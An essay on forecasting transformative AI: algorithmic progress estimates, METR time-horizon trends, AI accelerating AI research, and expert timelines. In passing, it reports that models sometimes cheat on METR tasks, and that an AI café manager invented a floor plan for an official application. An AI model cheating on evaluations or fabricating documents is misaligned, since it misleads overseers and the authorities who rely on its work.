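OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how its reception seemed to support claims that extra training compute had stopped helping. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 had a much higher capability score, 2.65 against 2.09. By the slope from Meta's models, matching GPT-5's score with compute alone would have taken about 28 times the compute used for GPT-4.5.

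The difference comes largely from what OpenAI did after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The next stage, post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths or programming problems, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way learn to try several approaches and correct their own mistakes.

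Reasoning models also need more inference compute, because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is for its "high" setting, which allows a lot of reasoning. On maths benchmarks, the scores of reasoning models have risen by roughly equal steps each time the number of tokens was multiplied by the same factor, so steady improvement again takes exponentially more computing. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated that switching from a conventional model to a reasoning model helps about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, although each answer costs much more.

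OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released several months before GPT-4.5, beats it with a score of 2.16. But GPT-4.5 scores higher than every other model without long reasoning in Ho and colleagues' list of notable examples, so its extra compute seems to have helped. OpenAI had found a way to make larger gains with less compute. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute would have wrongly put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even with exact compute figures for both.

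### How fast the compute requirement has fallen

The standard estimate of software progress comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The training compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every eight months, according to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, faster than any version of Moore's law. Over the whole period, better software made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while training compute grew roughly 10 million times. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* therefore concludes that better software mattered less than additional compute.

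Ho reconsidered this estimate in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2024 paper had wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made progress look much too fast or too slow, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

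Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to these models shows the compute requirement falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes post-training. It also measures the compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached, which may be much easier than going beyond it.

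Later developers can, for example, use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but someone must first train a model that has them.

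Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three similar estimates. Two are about the cost of training, and the post describes both as misleading, for different reasons. The third is about the fall in the cost of running a model, which the post attributes mostly to distillation.

Ho found published estimates of software progress ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because of direct comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from that comparison.

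A tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems hard to explain by changes in the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds the two designs too similar to explain a gain that large.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments in which they removed one component of a small modern language model or replaced it with an older version. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the method for keeping track of word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

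Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute for a modern model compared with an older type of network, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the measured figure by rough published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better datasets (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token (2×). The result was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

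Their explanation is that some inventions help much more at large scale. To test this, they compared LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Google researchers introduced transformers in 2017, and most language models now use them.

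Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each type. Increasing compute tenfold removed about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of the transformer's. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. According to the fitted scaling laws, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Replacing four of the transformer's newer components with older ones barely changed the slope of its scaling law, so those components don't explain why its advantage grows.

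Another gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to split compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law which implied that developers should put most of any additional compute into bigger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of data should grow about as fast as the model. With 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of text, while Hoffmann's formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula implies that the better split saves a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, and a factor of about 7 at 10^23.

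| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated reduction in compute at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7× |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

These figures are from the revised version of the paper. The total of 3,360 is about a seventh of the 2024 estimate of 22,000, but over eleven years the yearly rates are closer, at 2.1 and about 2.5 times. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce the computing needed by a factor of just 20. Moore's law, doubling every two years, gives a factor of 32 in ten years, so people who train small models may have gained more from hardware than from software.

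The weakness of this result is that the models were small. The largest had 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the LSTM's line by about five orders of magnitude to reach the computing budgets of 2023. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the fit at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Most of it still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

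The slopes might also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly studied large LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it relied on small models. But Droppo and Elibol also found in 2021, using speech data, that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Several other studies found that changing a network's design or optimizer hardly affects the slope. This matches what Gundlach and colleagues found for most of the inventions they tested, but not for the transformer.

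### Better data

Millidge instead attributes most of the large gains to better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now use carefully selected text, often artificial and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. Epoch AI cites billions in data-related spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, and revenue of over $1 billion for Surge AI, which produces training data. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because they trained all their models on the same web text.

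Patel and Han took a model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by benchmark scores instead of loss because the models had learned from different texts. At the largest amount of compute tested, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

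Using the newest data and the newest design together gave an improvement of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each design and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute don't necessarily multiply just because the effects on scores add. A forecaster who multiplied the two gains would overestimate progress threefold, much as one who multiplied the ablation results would.

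The results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on an older set of web pages. The benchmark consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowing about patents or code may have helped little.

Better data may help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to train a large model on the same pages many times. If they are right, the software progress that comes from better data shrinks with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows. The supply of text to select from is also limited, unless developers can keep producing useful artificial data.

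### Whether software keeps pace by itself

Suppose human-level AI needs about 1,000 times today's training compute. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, reaching that level takes 15 years. If better software also halves the compute required every eight months, the combined doubling time is about 5.5 months (1 ÷ (1/18 + 1/8)), and it takes 4.6 years.

This calculation assumes that software improves at the same rate however fast computing power grows. The eight-month estimate comes from a period when the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. If many of the software gains depended on that growth, a forecaster can't combine the eight-month estimate with a much slower hardware trend.

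Cunningham and colleagues express the problem in two equations. Researchers usually assume that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 10, each equation gives 100. Raising A to 1,000 gives 10,000 in the usual equation but still 100 in the alternative. If T then rises to 100 as well, the alternative also reaches 10,000. The better algorithms were available all along but were useless without more compute.

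Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT results show "conclusively" that the usual equation is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, but the results are enough reason not to take the equation for granted.

If all the past software gains came from using earlier discoveries at larger scale, slower growth in computing power would also slow software progress. Compute doubled about every six months, while the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight, so each doubling of compute brought about 0.74 of a halving. If compute now doubles only every eighteen months, software would add only 0.74 of a doubling in that time. The combined doubling time would then be 10.4 months, compared with 5.5 months if software kept improving at its earlier rate.

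Even this is too optimistic if the threshold is the amount of compute that today's methods need. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of transformers, trained with increasing compute, becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers. A threshold based on today's scaling laws already includes the transformer's advantage, so only new discoveries can lower it.

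| Where software gains come from | Time to close a thousandfold gap if compute doubles every 18 months | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| No software gains | 15 years | Never |
| New discoveries, which halve the requirement every eight months regardless of compute | 4.6 years | 6.7 years |
| Old discoveries at larger scale, with the threshold measured in the older method's compute | 8.6 years | Never |
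| Old discoveries at larger scale, with the threshold measured in the current method's compute | 15 years | Never |

The truth is probably between these cases. Researchers keep making discoveries, including how to train reasoning models, which came after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Larger training runs can also depend on better software. Patel and Han think that much research on model design mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. Without that work, developers could have bought the chips but might have been unable to use them for such large models.

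The past bias towards large scale may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have little reason to look for methods that need more compute than anyone can afford, and no way to test them. While budgets were growing, methods that work best on large machines were worth finding. If growth stopped, researchers might look harder for ways to improve small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accordingly treats dependence on scale as only weak evidence against extrapolating past software progress.

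Ho also observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But finding better data and methods also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the other 90% went into experiments.

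## From extrapolated capability trends to transformative AI

Most recent forecasts extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do, such as METR's time horizon or the ECI. Because the measure reflects the combined effect of hardware and software, the forecaster doesn't have to separate the two, or estimate how much computing a brain does. But the forecaster still has to choose a trend, assume it will continue, and decide what level would be enough for transformative AI. The forecast also still depends on computing power, though less visibly. Time horizons grew while training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so they would probably grow more slowly if spending levelled off.

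### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically, and time skilled people on most of them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to find the horizon. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

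In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (0.5–1.8) |
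| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The first five figures are from January. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered some of them slightly. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figure for Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

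The last two intervals overlap too much to show which model is better. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a model that completes nearly all the shorter ones could have almost any horizon above 16 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

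### Three doubling times from one series

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR's January estimates were 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

Someone who believes that AI progress changed pace in 2024 should use the 89-day doubling time, but that estimate comes from the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it. It also depends on the tasks, since the old set gives a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or growth of about 10-fold a year instead of 17-fold. Many commentators now use four months, which is between METR's two faster estimates.

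*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including cases where someone failed a task or nobody completed it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

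*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in the nine months between GPT-4o (May 2024), which had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So some of the fast growth since 2024 may be a one-off.

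### From a horizon to a date

If transformative AI requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would have to grow about 14-fold. That is 3.8 doublings, which would take 11 months if each doubling takes 89 days, or 24 months if each takes 196 days. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take another 3.6 doublings.

A forecaster might also want the system to succeed 80% of the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and finds that they are much shorter than 50% horizons but grow at about the same rate. For illustration, the table uses an assumed 80% horizon of 1.2 hours for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which adds 3.3 doublings.

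| Required horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| One month, 80% success | 7.1 | 21 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| One year, 50% success | 7.4 | 22 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| One year, 80% success | 10.7 | 31 months | 46 months | 69 months |

Counted from February 2026, these dates run from January 2027 to November 2031. Opus 4.6's horizon is also uncertain. Its range of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 11 to 23 months.

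The choice of required horizon can shift a forecast by months. In 2026 AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reduced the horizon at which its model says AI could take over the coding in AI research from three years of work to one, a difference of about 1.6 doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, so this change alone brings the date forward by six or seven months. There may be good reasons for the change, but we can't determine from METR's data which horizon is right, because no AI has yet taken over that work.

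Even forecasts of the horizon itself go wrong within months. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing, and had thought such progress might look like an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached only two to four hours, depending on the set of tasks.

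### What could bend the trend

Horizons may not keep doubling at a constant pace. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes the same time, a one-year horizon at 50% success would arrive in 32 months. It would arrive in 23 months if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in 44 months if each takes 10% longer. The data can't yet distinguish these cases, because METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

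METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It also sees no sign of growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, and METR points out that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where such a curve flattens.

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps with AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in training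 compute didn't cause the speed-up. Their best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

This is the best available evidence that research feedback has begun, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

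### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without causing a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software efficiency > 1

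The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research resources. Efficiency and resources both roughly triple each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. For the last factor, they estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if each ECI point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

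To estimate the actual productivity gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of AI tools from the time of the older model found no clear benefit to engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

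The margin between 9% and 15% could disappear under different assumptions. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research resources still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The feedback would then already be self-sustaining. But the link between compute and the ECI appears weaker among the models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. With that weaker link and a return of 1, the threshold rises to between 21% and 26%.

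In a newer survey, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. But that model is newer than Opus 4.8, so the gain is probably spread over more points, which would lower the rate per point. METR also treats these quick polls as very weak evidence, and one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

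The case for a flattening trend is older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten answered in an earlier post for CITP that designing machines might be like playing chess, where exponential growth in computing power and software had produced only steady gains in rating. He supposed that intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

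dI/dt = k × log(I)

If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log(T). It would be only about 15 times as high at T = 1,000 as at T = 100, compared with 10 times if growth were linear.

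Felten thought this very plausible but said that nobody can know for sure. The argument requires measuring intelligence on a scale where taking its logarithm makes sense, and his own two scales for chess show how easily the choice of scale changes the shape of a curve. The argument still refutes the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, because that depends on how strongly better AI improves research. Cunningham and colleagues turn the strength of this effect into something companies could measure.

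Shortages of other inputs could also weaken the feedback. If AI can do all of a laboratory's thinking but the experiments still need chips, computing power will limit progress. Wiblin relays an AI researcher's remark that some parts of a machine-learning doctorate that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, but progress stayed roughly constant because the problems were getting harder.

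AI may also improve some parts of training more than others, causing what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total computing needed falls to 55% of the original amount. Making that process a hundred times more efficient instead reduces the total only to 50.5%, and it can't fall below half unless the other process improves too.

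### Reliability and untidy work

A long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do a job of that length. A model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt and about a third on none, so repeated attempts help only with the remaining third.

Some work needs far higher reliability. The curve that puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a tenth of its 50% horizon would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. That is 11 doublings short of 12 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because the result would depend too much on a few faulty tasks, so this figure is only an illustration. At the pace of the past few years, 11 doublings would take between 2.7 and 5.9 years.

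Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and background knowledge. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to work such as driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of work is three orders of magnitude shorter than for software, it is ten doublings behind, or between two and a half and five and a half years if it improves at the same pace.

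OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on real work. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

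If we fit METR's curve to these percentages, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is one doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, though the horizons are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasises 80% success and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the popular forecasts imply. He concludes that those forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do and that the gap is widening. The same rough fit also shows slow growth at 80%, from about 13 minutes to 16, but these figures are far outside the range of the data.

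The difference in level is harder to interpret. METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers to a project, who can need ten times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would need, a task it counts as two hours might take a newcomer a day or more. That could explain most of the gap even if the agents are no worse at real work.

Running a business shows the weaknesses more clearly. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that the café's AI manager got through Swedish bureaucracy and hired two baristas, but also invented a floor plan for an official application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence of the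 model's limits. The models had more trouble with long-term strategy than with daily operations, and strategy is hard to train because feedback is slow and ambiguous.

### From capable systems to economic change

Transformative AI, by definition, has to change the economy. Cotra illustrated it with economic growth of about 30% a year. So far there is little sign of such a change in company results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

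*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, examines whether improvements in computing and AI will make economic growth accelerate sharply, and proposes ways to recognise such a change early. This depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, especially human labour. If it can replace them easily, people will spend more and more on computing as it gets cheaper, owners of capital will receive a growing share of income, and productivity will rise faster and faster. If it can't, whatever remains scarce will hold growth back. For example, if AI did nine tenths of all work for free and nothing could replace people in the last tenth, output per worker would rise tenfold and then stop rising. Spread over twenty years, that is growth of about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but well short of 30%.

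Nordhaus looked for these signs in economic statistics. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the idea predicts, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current AI boom. They also cover the whole economy, and AI could speed up its own development for some time before that affects national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that raise output, so the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones do not.

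### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

AI Futures updated its forecast again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives somewhat less than a 50% chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will appear in 2027. He presents this as a disagreement with AI Futures, so the group apparently puts the chance at 50% or higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Together, the experts' two medians suggest about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though combining medians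 this way is only a rough guide.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. AI Futures is forecasting when a system will be able to do AI research, while the Institute's panel is forecasting when one will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The second target includes the messy work that AI is worst at. A forecaster could expect the first in 2027 and the second much later without contradiction.

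A longer required horizon, however, can't explain a date as late as 2050. Even at the slowest of METR's three rates, the horizon would double more than 44 times between February 2026 and 2050, reaching over a hundred billion working years, which is longer than any job. Forecasters who expect 2050 must think that the trend will slow greatly, or that success on METR's tasks has little to do with success in most occupations.

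Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Forecasters who expect research to be fully automated in 2027 assume AI will keep speeding it up, but even some of them underestimated the effect. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

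Timing also explains some of the gap, because the Institute's panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But in May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was already giving a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

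Benchmark results can be used to correct a forecast of the trend, but they are weaker evidence of whether AI will get better at untidy work, which the later dates depend on. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. Tidy and untidy tasks have no common scale, so nobody can yet measure whether the gap in AI's performance between them is shrinking or growing.
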